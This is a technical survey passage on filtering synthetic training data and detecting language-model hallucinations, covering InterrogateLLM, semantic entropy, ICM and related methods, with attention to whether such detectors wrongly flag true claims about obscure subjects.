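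The ranking also tests whether a query is specific. A query such as "What are the effects of the disease?" fits hundreds of medical documents, so its source will rarely come first. Dai and colleagues found that most discarded pairs had queries that were too general or contained invented details. Others were good pairs, but the search model had ranked another document higher. Filtering hurt performance on the datasets with the fewest generated queries, perhaps because the model overfitted to the few that remained.

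### Agreement without a passage

Many newer filters check reasoning problems, which have no passage to consult. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had a model write problems with an answer to each. The model then solved each problem several more times from the question alone, and the filter kept a problem only if the most common new answer matched the original. This left 2,926 of 5,000 problems, and the average test score of a model trained on them rose from 53.0 to 57.2 percent. A looser filter, which only required at least half of the new answers to agree with one another, kept 4,034 problems, and the average score was 55.1 percent.

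Yu and colleagues assume that the rejected problems either had wrong answers or were too difficult. Their filter can't distinguish the two, and other projects handle the ambiguity differently. *DS²-Instruct* (2026) treats low agreement as a sign of poor quality and discards questions whose most common answer gets too few votes. *V-Zero* (2026) also discards questions with very high agreement, because a model learns little from questions it can already answer. *pdfQA* (2026) was meant to be a difficult test, so it excludes the 67.5 percent of otherwise error-free pairs that a model could answer fully.

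Selecting training examples by agreement can work better than selecting them by correctness. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes training a model to compare answers to questions about images. Examples selected by majority vote improved its results on two tests by 8.6 and 9.5 percent compared with examples selected using the known correct answers. Part of the gain came from the vote keeping more examples, but some remained when the two sets were the same size.

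### Lost difficulty and diversity

*SPARQ* (2025) measured both sides of the trade-off on synthetic mathematics problems. A model tried each problem 16 times, and the researchers compared its success rate with the problem's validity, counting a problem as valid if a stronger model's answer matched the intended one. Problems that the first model solved more often were much more likely to be valid. Some of this pattern may come from the validity test, since the stronger model can also fail on hard but valid problems. Yet with the amount of training data held fixed, training on harder problems gave better results than training on easier ones, by more than 2.5 points in the largest comparison. A filter that kept only the easily solved problems would therefore remove many errors along with some of the most useful material.

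The same project counted how many different combinations of mathematical skills the problems required. Removing problems that the model never solved or nearly always solved reduced the count from about 4,250 to 2,000 for one generation method and from 5,000 to 3,000 for another. Deleting problems at random would also have lost some combinations, so these figures don't show how much the filter favored common ones.

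A loss of variety may explain why filtering sometimes makes training data worse. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write passages, questions and answers, then answer the questions again. On questions about COVID-19, round-trip filtering raised exact match from 30.8 to 31.9 percent when GPT-4 was given one example of the task, but lowered it from 31.2 to 30.8 percent with two examples. On a larger collection of policy questions, filtering lowered exact match in both cases, from 32.2 to 30.8 percent with one example. They suggest that the unfiltered data was more diverse, but they didn't measure diversity, and the differences are small.

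A filter can also change how difficult a set of questions is while hardly affecting the share that are valid. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) used two models to select questions of suitable difficulty, and required the model that wrote each question to answer it correctly from the passage. Human annotators judged 87.6 percent of all questions valid, and the rate was similar for those that passed and those that failed. The questions that passed were much harder for people, who answered 42.8 percent of them exactly, compared with 63.4 percent of those that failed.

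### When the filter prefers broken questions

Selecting difficult questions can backfire when many of them are difficult because they make no sense. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied R-Zero, a system in which one model writes mathematics problems and another learns by solving them. R-Zero rewards the writer most when half of the solver's answers agree. It then keeps problems on which 30 to 80 percent of the answers agree, and treats the most common answer as correct.

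Li and colleagues had a stronger model check 200 problems from each round of training. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth, and was only 27.6 percent among the fifth-round problems that passed the filter. In that round, an invalid problem was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. Problems with missing or contradictory conditions can produce scattered answers, which make them look suitably difficult. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers, which serve as labels, also fell, from 79 percent early in training to 63 percent later.

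Li and colleagues tested whether the invalid problems did any harm by training one model on 1,273 problems, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 percent across seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.5 percent for the other. They also found that three types of problem made up 59.5 percent of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalises repetition but identifies it by similar wording, and it had divided the most common type among 22 groups.

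Their own system checks validity before it measures agreement. They first used labels from a stronger model to train the solver to reject broken problems, and added a check for problems that reword the same task. After ten rounds, the solver's average score was 5.8 points higher than the original model's, while R-Zero's was 11.6 points lower.

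## Do detectors based on reconstruction penalise rare truths?

Round-trip filtering hides an answer and has a model recover it from the question. InterrogateLLM instead shows a model the answer and has it recover the question. It is meant to detect *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model makes up. There are good reasons to expect such a detector to flag too many true claims about obscure subjects, but none of the studies described below counted how often this happens.

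Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

1. A model reads a few example questions with their answers, then answers a new question.
2. The detector reverses the examples so that each answer comes before its question, and puts the model's new answer at the end.
3. The same model or a different one continues the pattern by writing a question to fit the new answer. It does this five times, with a little more randomness each time.
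4. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts are, compares the five rebuilt questions with the real one.
5. The detector flags the answer if the average similarity is below 0.91.

Yehuda and colleagues chose the threshold using pairs of similar and dissimilar questions from another dataset, so they didn't need answers labelled true or false.

### A famous book and an obscure one

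One of their tests asks who wrote a certain book and when it came out. The table applies the method to *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and to a novel by Marta Lind, the invented writer from earlier sections. The similarity figures are invented too.

| Book | Answer | True? | Rebuilt questions ask about | Average similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | George Orwell, 1949 | yes | *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 0.99 | pass |
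| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | George Orwell, 1945 | no | *Animal Farm* | 0.88 | flag |
| Lind's novel | Marta Lind, 2011 | yes | five made-up titles | 0.86 | flag |
| Lind's novel | Marta Lind, 2014 | no | five made-up titles | 0.86 | flag |

The method works for Orwell because the wrong year leads the model to a different book. The model has learned too little about Lind to get from her name and a year to a title, so its answer is a guess whether the year is right or wrong. The true and false answers get the same score, as with the birthdays discussed earlier, and the detector flags both.

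Even a model that knows an answer well may not be able to rebuild the question. If its probabilities are consistent in both directions, Bayes' rule gives:

P(question | answer) = P(answer | question) × P(question) / P(answer)

The second factor on the right is how common the question is. Agatha Christie published both *Murder on the Orient Express* and *Why Didn't They Ask Evans?* in 1934. Suppose a model gives the correct author and year equally reliably for both, no other book fits the answer "Agatha Christie, 1934", and questions about the first book are 19 times as common. From that answer, the model will rebuild the question about the first book 95 percent of the time and the question about the second 5 percent of the time. If the real question was about the second book, there is a 77 percent chance that none of five attempts will produce it. The detector would probably flag a correct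 answer that the model gives reliably, only because people usually ask about the other book.

Real models are not fully consistent in this way, and InterrogateLLM measures similarity instead of probability, so the calculation shows only the direction of the bias. Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble when many questions share an answer, as when "Finnish" is the right answer for thousands of writers. They also found the opposite problem with film casts, where the method can miss one wrong name because the rest of the list still points to the right film.

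### Asking the same question again

Other detectors sample several answers to the original question and check whether they disagree. SelfCheckGPT, as Yehuda and colleagues describe it, samples extra answers, uses a language model to judge whether each one supports the original answer, and averages the judgments.

*Semantic entropy* measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. In the version described in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a model answers five times, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, then:

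semantic entropy = −sum of p × log p over all groups

For five answers, semantic entropy ranges from 0, when all mean the same, to 1.61, when all differ in meaning. Suppose we ask which language Lind writes in, and the model answers "Swedish" four times and "Finnish" once. The entropy is then −(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) = 0.50. SelfCheckGPT would favor the false claim, "Swedish", because more of the answers support it. Semantic entropy gives both claims the same score, 0.50, because it scores the question as a whole.

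| Method | What the model sees | What it predicts | What the detector compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip filtering | passage and question | answer | new answer with original answer |
| InterrogateLLM | answer | question | rebuilt questions with real question |
| SelfCheckGPT | question | more answers | new answers with original answer |
| Semantic entropy | question | several answers | answers with one another |

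Strictly speaking, a reconstruction score measures how well a model reproduces a claim it has not seen. SelfCheckGPT comes close, because the share of new answers that support a claim roughly estimates the probability that the model would make that claim. InterrogateLLM reconstructs the question instead of the claim. Semantic entropy isn't reconstruction, because it never compares the answers with a claim.

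### How well the detectors work

Yehuda and colleagues tested their method on answers about film casts and books. The table shows the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Answers from | Test | SelfCheckGPT | InterrogateLLM, same model rebuilds | InterrogateLLM, three models rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
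| GPT-3 | films | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| GPT-3 | books | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.710 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | films | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.874 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | books | 0.784 | 0.761 | 0.822 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | films | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.842 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | books | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.807 |

When the same model answered the question and rebuilt it, InterrogateLLM was only slightly better than SelfCheckGPT, and in one case it was worse. Most of the gain for the Llama models came from using other models to help rebuild the question. Both methods sometimes failed because a model repeated its own mistake. SelfCheckGPT's extra answers often contained the same error as the original, and with InterrogateLLM, a model that had invented an answer could sometimes reconstruct the right question from it.

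Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, ran several detectors on eight newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. The seven tests covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Averaged over all models and tests, the results were:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model states its own confidence | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 |
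| InterrogateLLM | 0.72 |
| CHORD | 0.80 |

InterrogateLLM was the best of the existing methods. CHORD, the new method, looks for patterns in a model's internal activity that accompanied errors in labelled answers from other models. It doesn't reconstruct anything. Deng and colleagues counted "I don't know" as truthful, so part of each score may come from recognising refusals.

Some errors are much harder to detect. In *The Confidence Manifold*, semantic entropy reached only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because models often state misconceptions consistently. Deng and colleagues got about 0.69 on the same test with different models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions about scientists that a model gets wrong even though it can correctly state the underlying facts when asked about them separately. Detectors that measure uncertainty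 reached only 0.53 to 0.58 on these errors, while a method with access to full profiles of the scientists reached 0.99.

### Errors or unfamiliar subjects?

A detector can get a good AUROC by recognising obscure subjects, because models make more mistakes about them. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked two models 12,293 factual questions and divided the subjects into three groups by their monthly Wikipedia page views. They also distinguished two kinds of error. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. For a person it knows nothing about, it may simply name some plausible city. To tell these apart, they blocked the model's access to the subject's name while it was producing the answer and measured how much its predictions changed. For Llama-3, the results were:

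| Answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, from an association with the subject | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, without such an association | 94% | 34% |

Detectors that used Llama-3's internal states separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For errors that came from an association, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69. But most of the correct answers were about popular subjects and most of the unassociated errors were about obscure ones, so the higher figures may partly reflect how familiar the subject was.

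A crude rule could use familiarity alone, flagging every answer about an obscure subject and passing all the others. On 100 answers from each column, it would catch 95 of the 143 wrong answers and pass 52 of the 57 correct ones, for an AUROC of 0.79, but it would flag every true claim about an obscure subject. InterrogateLLM averaged 0.72 in the CHORD tests, which used different questions, so the two scores don't show which method is better. They do show that a detector can reach a respectable AUROC without reading the answers.

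Comparing only true and false answers to the same question can expose such a rule. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) calls the resulting score *within-question AUROC*. The crude rule would score 0.5, because both answers concern the same subject. Semantic entropy would too, because it gives every answer to a question the same value. Detectors could also rely on shortcuts other than popularity. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that a detector could learn to predict a correct answer whenever a question offers only two choices.

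A language model can recognise a famous person's name and still get facts about them wrong. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of a Polish language model on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, some famous, some real but obscure, and some invented. The model's internal activity, measured before it began to answer, separated famous subjects from obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Yet under strict grading, the largest model answered correctly and reliably about only 19 of the 42 famous athletes. The smallest did so for none of them, and it invented achievements for people whose names it recognised.

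Detectors may also respond more to consistency than to truth. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 older models the same multiple-choice questions in different forms, such as with the options reordered. They called an answer consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the question led to the same choice at least 80 percent of the time. They computed four detection scores, including one modelled on SelfCheckGPT, on three tests. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and test, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. On TruthfulQA, none of the four differed significantly between right and wrong answers. The SelfCheckGPT score, however, was significantly related to correctness on the other two tests.

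*Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models answered incorrectly, about 40 to 70 percent of the names they gave were more popular than the right answer. For instance, a model asked who directed a certain film might name a better-known director. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models' accuracy fell from 45 percent when they chose little-known options to 3 percent when they chose the most popular ones, while their confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. Such low accuracy suggests that popular options were rarely correct in this test, so the drop may be much smaller on everyday questions.

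### Evidence in the detectors' favor

In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity and scores each short claim in an answer. In biographies, its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.953 for people with more than 100,000 Wikipedia page views a month to 0.937 for people with fewer than 10,000. However, they labelled each claim by how often the model's other answers failed to support it, not by independent fact-checking. The results therefore show that the detector can predict whether a model will repeat a claim about an obscure person, but they don't show whether it can predict if the claim is true.

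Other results from the same project fit this reading. Judged by these labels, a version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.908, while FActScore, which is designed to check claims against an outside source, scored only 0.779. In the training data, the average claim about a little-known person lacked support in 48 percent of the model's other answers, compared with 16 percent for a famous person. A detector that looks for such support will therefore flag many more claims about little-known people. Many of those claims are surely false, but the labels can't show how many are true.

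Zhang and colleagues also report that INSIDE, another detector, ranked answers the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.315. They attribute this to correct but improbable words, such as those in "born in 1879 in Ulm". This would be direct evidence of a penalty on rare truths, but they didn't test the explanation. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with Brzezinka's description of INSIDE as comparing internal activity across several answers instead of scoring individual words.

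Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*. They asked nine models 1,433 questions that each require several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Each model answered directly, then again in steps, which for this question meant listing the founding members, naming their capitals and picking the northernmost. Across models and datasets, from easy to hard, the two answers agreed more often where accuracy was higher, with correlations of up to 0.98. But each data point was a model's average on a whole dataset, so the correlations don't show how reliable agreement is for a single claim.

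They also provide a figure that we can convert into a false-alarm rate. Their *reliability multiplier* is the number of correct direct answers that agree with the stepwise answer, divided by the number of correct ones that don't. If the multiplier is R, a filter that rejects every disagreement will reject 1/(1 + R) of the correct answers:

| Models | Reliability multiplier | Correct answers rejected |
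|---|---|---|
| About 8 billion parameters | often near 1 or below | often about 50% or more |
| 30 to 70 billion | typically 2 to 10 | 9–33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best results | above 50 | less than 2% |

For the strongest model, then, the filter can reject very few correct answers. A model that always agreed with itself would also have a perfect multiplier while catching no errors, so the figure means little without the share of errors caught. Madhwal and colleagues report that their method detected errors better than standard uncertainty measures. It had an advantage over an ordinary filter, because they had checked by hand that every set of steps was equivalent to the original question. They split their results by dataset but not by the popularity of the subject, so the rejected correct answers could still be concentrated among obscure subjects.

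Resampling also works fairly well on some famous subjects. In Brzezinka's study, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers about famous athletes with an AUROC of up to 0.87.

### Facts that a model ranks first but never states

A model can fail to support a true claim even when it contains information that favors that claim. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues tested this in *Inside-Out* (2025) with about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, book authors, product makers and musicians' record labels. They had three models answer each question 1,000 times and added the correct answer if it was missing. Then they measured how often different scores ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one.

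Some of the scores used only the models' output, such as the probability of the answer or the probability that the model would call it true. Another came from a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the models' internal activity. The classifier ranked answers better than any of the output scores, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for the Gemma model and 14 percent for Llama.

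For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. If another source supplied the correct answer to one of these questions and a detector checked it against the model's own answers, none of them would support it, whether the detector sampled five or 1,000. If a detector like SelfCheckGPT checked the correct answers to all the questions in the set, it would therefore flag more than half of them. This is an inference, since Gekhman and colleagues didn't test such a detector. It applies only to claims from other sources, because a model can't be wrongly flagged for a true answer it never gives.

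In 9 percent of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier still ranked it above every wrong one. A detector that uses the model's internal activity could keep some of these true claims, but it needs labelled answers for training. For the other questions with no correct samples, the classifier ranked at least one wrong answer above the correct one.

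A model can also write one answer while assigning a higher probability to another. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of France". Afterwards, some models stated the false capital even when the true one had the higher probability. Resampling would have counted these answers against the truth, while a reconstruction score based on probability would have favored the truth.

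### How to count the false alarms

The usual measures of a detector don't measure how many true claims it flags. On GPT-3's answers about film casts, InterrogateLLM's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of errors caught and the share of true answers passed, was 73.9 percent. It would get that score if it caught every error but flagged 52 percent of the true answers, or if it flagged no true answers but caught only 48 percent of the errors.

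The capitals of countries are an exception because GPT-3 named all of them correctly, so every flag was a false alarm. InterrogateLLM flagged about one of the 181 answers when GPT-3 rebuilt the questions, and about three when a Llama model did. These are some of the best-known facts in the world, and each capital points clearly to one country. These results show how well the method can treat familiar truths, but not how it treats obscure ones.

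Brzezinka nearly made the missing comparison, with 42 obscure but real athletes and several detection scores. However, the study graded only the answers about famous athletes, so we don't know which answers about the obscure athletes were true.

A suitable test would pair true and false claims about the same subjects, check them against an outside source, and apply one threshold to all of them. It would then report the shares of true and false claims flagged at each level of subject popularity. It should also separate obscure subjects from unusual facts. For example, a detector might treat the typical fact that an obscure Stockholm novelist writes in Swedish very differently from the unusual fact that a famous one writes in Finnish.

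To estimate a false-alarm rate to within about 5 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 400 true claims in each group. If they used a model's own answers, and only 5 percent of its answers about obscure subjects were correct, they would have to ask 8,000 questions about those subjects. It would be easier to take true claims from a reliable database and have the detector check them. InterrogateLLM and SelfCheckGPT could do this, but semantic entropy could not, because it scores the question without using the claim.

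## What happens when labels are chosen because they predict one another?

The detectors in the previous section check one claim or answer at a time. *Internal Coherence Maximization*, or ICM, labels a whole collection of claims as true or false together, looking for labels that are each easy to predict from all the others. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* to train language models without human labels on tasks that people can't judge reliably. They reason that a model has already learned concepts such as truth from its training text, and that labels which predict one another will probably express one of those concepts. But incorrect labels can also predict one another, and the correct label for an unusual fact may be hard to predict from the other labels.

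### How ICM scores a set of labels

The main part of the score is *mutual predictability*. If x is a claim, y is its label and D is the whole set of labelled claims, then:

mutual predictability of D = sum over all claims of log P(y | x, all the other claims with their labels)

To calculate one term, the researchers put the other claims and their labels in a prompt, add the remaining claim, and take the probability that the model gives to its label. Predictability alone isn't enough, because labelling everything "true" makes every label easy to predict. The full score therefore subtracts the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled true:

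score = α × mutual predictability − contradictions

The researchers choose the weight α, and Wen and colleagues start with 50. They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Hacking unit tests means making a program pass its automatic checks without doing its job.) Exactly one of the first two claims should be true, and exactly one of the last two. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity all four labels in a row have the same one:

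| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The second row is as orderly as the first, with harmless and harmful swapped. It scores lower because the model associates honesty and correct code with harmlessness. The formula counts each of the last row's two contradictory pairs twice, but the row still scores best because the penalty is small compared with 50 times the predictability. Wen and colleagues also found that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly.

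### The search

With 2,560 claims, there are far too many combinations of labels to try them all. ICM builds up a good set gradually:

1. Label eight claims at random.
2. Pick a claim, whether or not it already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent labels for the two claims involved and keep the pair with the best score.
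4. Keep the change if the total score has risen. If it has fallen, keep the change with probability exp(change/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search.
5. Return to step 2.

Occasionally accepting a lower score helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. T starts at 10, and at that value the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 10 about 37 percent of the time. After 2,560 steps, T is about 1.1, and the search keeps such a change only about 0.02 percent of the time. In a test on TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped only moderately when all eight starting labels were wrong, because later steps could correct them.

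ICM resembles *leave-one-out* checking, in which a statistician predicts each survey record from all the others and looks for large differences between the predicted and recorded values. A version of ICM for large collections divides the claims into groups, trains the model on all but one group, and uses it to relabel the group left out. The predicted label has a similar role to an agency's anticipated value.

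However, ICM shows the model the full claim and predicts only its label. For the sentence "Marta Lind writes in Finnish", a reconstruction score depends on the probability of "Finnish", while ICM uses the probability that the whole sentence is labelled true. A model could assign a low probability to Finnish as the language of a Stockholm novelist and still correctly label the sentence true.

The agency also differs from ICM in starting with outside information. A bakery reports its own sales, and the agency can return to that report if its prediction turns out to be wrong. ICM starts with random labels and gets all the later ones from the model. Each new label then becomes part of the evidence for the others.

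### Results against human and correct labels

Wen and colleagues trained or prompted models with labels from different sources, then measured accuracy on separate test questions. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model decided whether a solution was correct. For Alpaca, it chose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. In the last task, it guessed which of two blog posts a man had written.

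| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Human labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% |

ICM came within about one percentage point of correct labels on the three tasks that have them. On Alpaca, where the standard was the majority view of four people, ICM beat training labels that each came from one person. Human annotators guessed bloggers' gender correctly only 60 percent of the time, so people could not have supplied good labels for that task. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

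ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) found the same when they used ICM to predict the opinions of different countries and political groups. They conclude that coherence can matter more than the accuracy of individual labels. That is useful for training a model but less reassuring for a fact filter, because comparing the labels with one another will not reveal ICM's mistakes if they fit in with its correct labels.

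The original results may also be somewhat too favorable. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce two of them with the original code and settings in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it rose to about 65 percent, then fell to about 60. Without correct labels, a user wouldn't know when to stop the search.

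Shrivastava and colleagues also suspect that some correct labels leaked into the TruthfulQA test. Its consistency rule, as they describe it, requires two answers to the same question to have the same label exactly when their correct labels are the same. If the model recognises one answer as obviously false, the rule can reveal the labels of the others. On GSM8K and Alpaca, much simpler methods performed almost as well as training on a small set of correct labels, so matching that performance was not a very demanding test.

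### When another feature stands out more than truth

A set of labels can fit together because it follows some other pattern than truth. An earlier method, *contrast-consistent search* or CCS, looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. Its measure of error is:

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

Here p is the score for "yes" and q the score for "no" as an answer to a question. The error is zero whenever either score is 1 and the other is 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can therefore give zero error. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. CCS and two similar methods then often sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to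 chance. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted Alice's opinion.

Logical consistency is generally a weak requirement. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) define a set of probabilities as coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. For instance, the chances of warm rain and cold rain must add up to the chance of rain. A forecast can meet this condition and still be wrong.

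Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability to deal with this problem, and ICM did much better than CCS on the three tasks where they compared the two. But mutual predictability favors *salient* patterns, which are those that stand out to the model. To show this, they invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun" and asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model did not already associate a poem's quality with the sun.

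Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another concept is more salient than the desired one. They used a related method, *bootstrapped few-shot prompting*, instead of ICM itself. In this method, a model labels some claims, then sees those labels as examples while it labels claims again. The method does not explicitly search for the labels that best predict one another, though repeated labelling may make the labels more mutually predictable. Shrivastava and colleagues had found it about as accurate as ICM and much faster, taking about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples, while ICM took hours to label 256.

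In one experiment, Canavan and colleagues showed the models a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and changed a detail that had nothing to do with which was right:

| Added detail | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution | drop of more than 10 points |
| One solution has extra punctuation | within 5 points |
| One solution is in a different tense | within 2 points |

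They suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient detail. In another experiment, they asked whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every method, including bootstrapped few-shot prompting, gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only one family of methods, which combined many patterns from the model's internal activity, avoided this. The results were less uniform for online comments. When asked which comments were sexually explicit, most methods gave labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness, but bootstrapped few-shot prompting did not.

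### Mostly true collections and questions without answers

Most of the tests in which these methods did well had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, but a fact filter may have to work on a collection in which nearly every claim is true. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 claims are false and that no two claims contradict each other. With the correct labels in the prompt, the model gives each "true" label a probability of 0.99 and each "false" label 0.5, so mutual predictability is about −16.9. If every claim is labeled true and each label gets 0.995, it rises to −5.0. A search for the highest mutual predictability would therefore choose the second labeling and miss all ten false claims. The consistency rule could not correct this, because it only acts on contradictions.

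Canavan and colleagues tested a similar imbalance with sequences of computer commands, a few of which installed malicious software. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, no method that used them reached an AUROC above 0.75. A classifier trained on easy, labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model because it did not use the unbalanced examples, but it reached only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Imbalance didn't always hurt. On mathematics problems, CCS did at least as well with only incorrect solutions in training as with an equal mix, but did worse with only correct ones.

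Some claims have no correct label. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as one about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions scores in between. They measured this with:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all the scores

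The measure gives equal weight to the two kinds of claim. If the average scores are the same, and the variance is 4 for mathematics and 3 for politics, relative confidence is 2/3.5, or 57 percent. If the scores for political opinions stay close to the middle, with a variance of 0.25, relative confidence rises to 94 percent. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems, but none of the methods that worked without labels for these claims reached a relative confidence of 60 percent, which means their confidence was about the same for opinions as for calculations.

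Canavan and colleagues' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), describes two ways this went wrong. Some methods learned to tell mathematics from politics instead of true from false. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels fit together well, since anyone who knows the pattern can predict them, but they follow a political position rather than the facts. The mixture of subjects, which Canavan and colleagues acknowledge was artificial, made the first mistake easier.

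They also tried two remedies. One combined many patterns from the model's internal activity, in the hope that at least some would track truth. The other added labelled examples of an easier task. Both helped in some tests, but neither worked reliably. For example, the combination that avoided political leaning still confused explicit comments with toxic ones.

### How an unusual truth could become "false"

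Suppose a collection contains 40 claims about the languages of other Stockholm novelists. The search has labelled every claim that a novelist writes in Swedish as true and every claim that one writes in another language as false. The model has no information about Lind. Given the claim that she writes in Finnish, it assigns "false" a probability of 0.95 based on the pattern in the other labels.

The correct label, "true", contributes −3.00 to mutual predictability, while "false" would contribute −0.05. The correct label also makes the pattern a little less clear. If this lowers the probability of each of the other 40 labels from 0.95 to 0.94, mutual predictability falls by another 0.42. Labelling Lind's claim "true" instead of "false" therefore lowers mutual predictability by about 3.37 in total, or 168 points of the score when α is 50. If the random start gave the claim the correct label,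 the search would change it to "false" on a later visit, because it always tries the label to which the model gives the highest probability.

Checking for contradictions would not help. If the collection also includes the claim that Lind writes in Swedish, the search can wrongly label that claim true and the Finnish one false without any contradiction between the two labels.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this concern in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026). They study a close relative of mutual predictability, in which each answer is predicted only from the ones before it, and show that maximizing that measure amounts to looking for the set of answers with the shortest description. An exception makes the description longer. At the probabilities above, Lind's correct label takes 4.3 bits to record and the wrong one takes 0.07.

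They also give the example of an imaginary population in which 30 percent of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. 35 percent use mustard on burgers and 35 percent use ketchup on fries, but only 17.5 percent do both. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, although it isn't the most popular choice for either food. Similarly, a search for coherent labels could reject a label that the model would assign to the claim on its own.

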